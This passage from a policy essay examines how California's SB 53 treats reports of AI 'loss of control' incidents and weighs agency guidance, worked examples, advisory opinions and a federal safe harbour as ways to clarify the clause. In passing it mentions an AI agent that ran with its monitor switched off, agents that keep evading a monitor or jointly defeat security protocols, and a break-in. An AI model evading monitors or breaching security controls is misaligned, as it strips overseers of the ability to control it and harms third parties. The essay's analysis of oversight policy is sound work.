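New York's amended Act isn't in force yet, so the state's regulator has no reporting duty to enforce. In Europe, OpenAI notified the authorities about the break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Under European Commission guidelines quoted by METR, a model's life begins with its main training run, and its developer must keep assessing its risks from then on. This supports the Commission's view that it can examine failures that occur before a model's release, although guidelines can't override the AI Act. The quoted passages don't define loss of control.

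No official incident counts exist yet, because Cal OES's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. The summary will be anonymous and aggregated. If it shows no incidents, readers won't know whether models behaved well, companies failed to notice problems, or everyone read the definition narrowly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

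The counts will also miss much of what agents do outside the largest companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call for independent reporting on open models and agents, citing researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a self-spreading computer worm. The public can already report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, but the definition of such an incident covers only frontier models, and the agency doesn't have to review these reports.

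The reporting duty has therefore had little public testing. Neither critics nor supporters can point to a company that tried to report and found it impossible, or to a published report that worked as intended. OpenAI doesn't seem to think a broader duty would be unworkable. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes the company's proposal to cover conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face break-in but not the agent that had its monitor switched off, since that agent affected no third party. The word "could" would also need a limit, or the proposal might cover harmless conduct that might have led to a breach.

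### Clarifying a clause without amending it

| Method | How it could work for SB 53 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Cal OES explains what "loss of control" covers | May require formal rulemaking; doesn't bind the Attorney General |
| Worked examples | Cal OES publishes invented cases with answers | Unusual cases stay uncertain |
| Advisory opinion | A company asks about a type of event before it happens | Too slow once the 15 days have started |
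| Safe harbour | A company follows an approved federal standard instead | Only as clear as the federal standard |
| Power to update definitions | An agency rewrites "loss of control" by regulation | The legislature must first grant the power |

Worked examples would probably help developers most. In 2021 the EU's data-protection regulators described 18 invented data breaches and explained which ones a company would have to report. Cal OES could do the same with the agent whose monitor was off all weekend, then vary one fact at a time, such as adding a second monitor, an injury or a test designed to elicit deception. The examples would show developers how the agency judges materiality without implying that there is an exact threshold.

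Guidance is hard to issue in California because state law bars agencies from using general rules that haven't gone through formal rulemaking, known as "underground regulations". In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state's Supreme Court refused to give effect to an overtime policy that a labour agency had put in an enforcement manual without formal rulemaking. The Court distinguished such policies from advice given in a particular case. Cal OES would face less legal risk if it answered individual questions or went through rulemaking, but SB 53 doesn't expressly give it a general power to define incidents.

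Advisory opinions work best for events that happen repeatedly. The inspector general of the U.S. health department, for example, tells companies whether a planned business arrangement would risk penalties under the anti-kickback law. The office has 60 days to answer, and its opinion binds the department and the company that asked. That would be far too slow for an incident that has just happened, but it would suit a company whose agents keep evading the same monitor. California's Attorney General doesn't give such opinions to private companies, but a legislator could ask for one on what "loss of control" means. The opinion wouldn't bind a court, though judges usually give such opinions considerable weight.

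SB 53 contains a safe harbour. Cal OES can approve a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows it counts as complying with the state's reporting rules. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standard violates California law, even if the standard was originally voluntary. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that three federal agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents in October, and that an official is designing a process for companies to report incidents to the federal government. Either might eventually qualify, but a safe harbour that doesn't define loss of control would leave the same uncertainty.

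The main objection to all these methods is that they let unelected officials decide what the law means. Legislators voted for the words "loss of control", and an agency that keeps widening their meaning could create duties that no legislature would have passed. Its interpretation might also change with each new governor. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation credits SB 53 with a clear and narrow scope, and expects reports under the law to give policymakers the information they need to refine their laws. On that view, officials should collect the evidence but leave changes to the definition to legislators.

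But officials already interpret the law whenever they decide whether to investigate. Snow's answer at the hearing was also an interpretation, given with little explanation and no chance for anyone to comment beforehand. Published guidance at least lets companies and critics see the reasoning and challenge it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

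A legislature could meet much of the objection by shielding companies from penalties when they rely on a published example, and by barring the state from penalising a company merely for departing from one. Officials could then use guidance to reduce uncertainty without creating new duties. However, a careless example could excuse dangerous conduct, so Cal OES would need to be able to withdraw it for future incidents.

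The objection will be stronger if California attaches heavier consequences to its definitions. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom issued in September, refers in its recitals to agents working together to defeat companies' security protocols. The recommendations that followed, summarised in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline standards, and let it order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. An agency can reasonably use guidance to decide which malfunctions belong in a confidential report. But if the same words would let the agency shut down a product that millions of people use, legislators should define what triggers a shutdown themselves.
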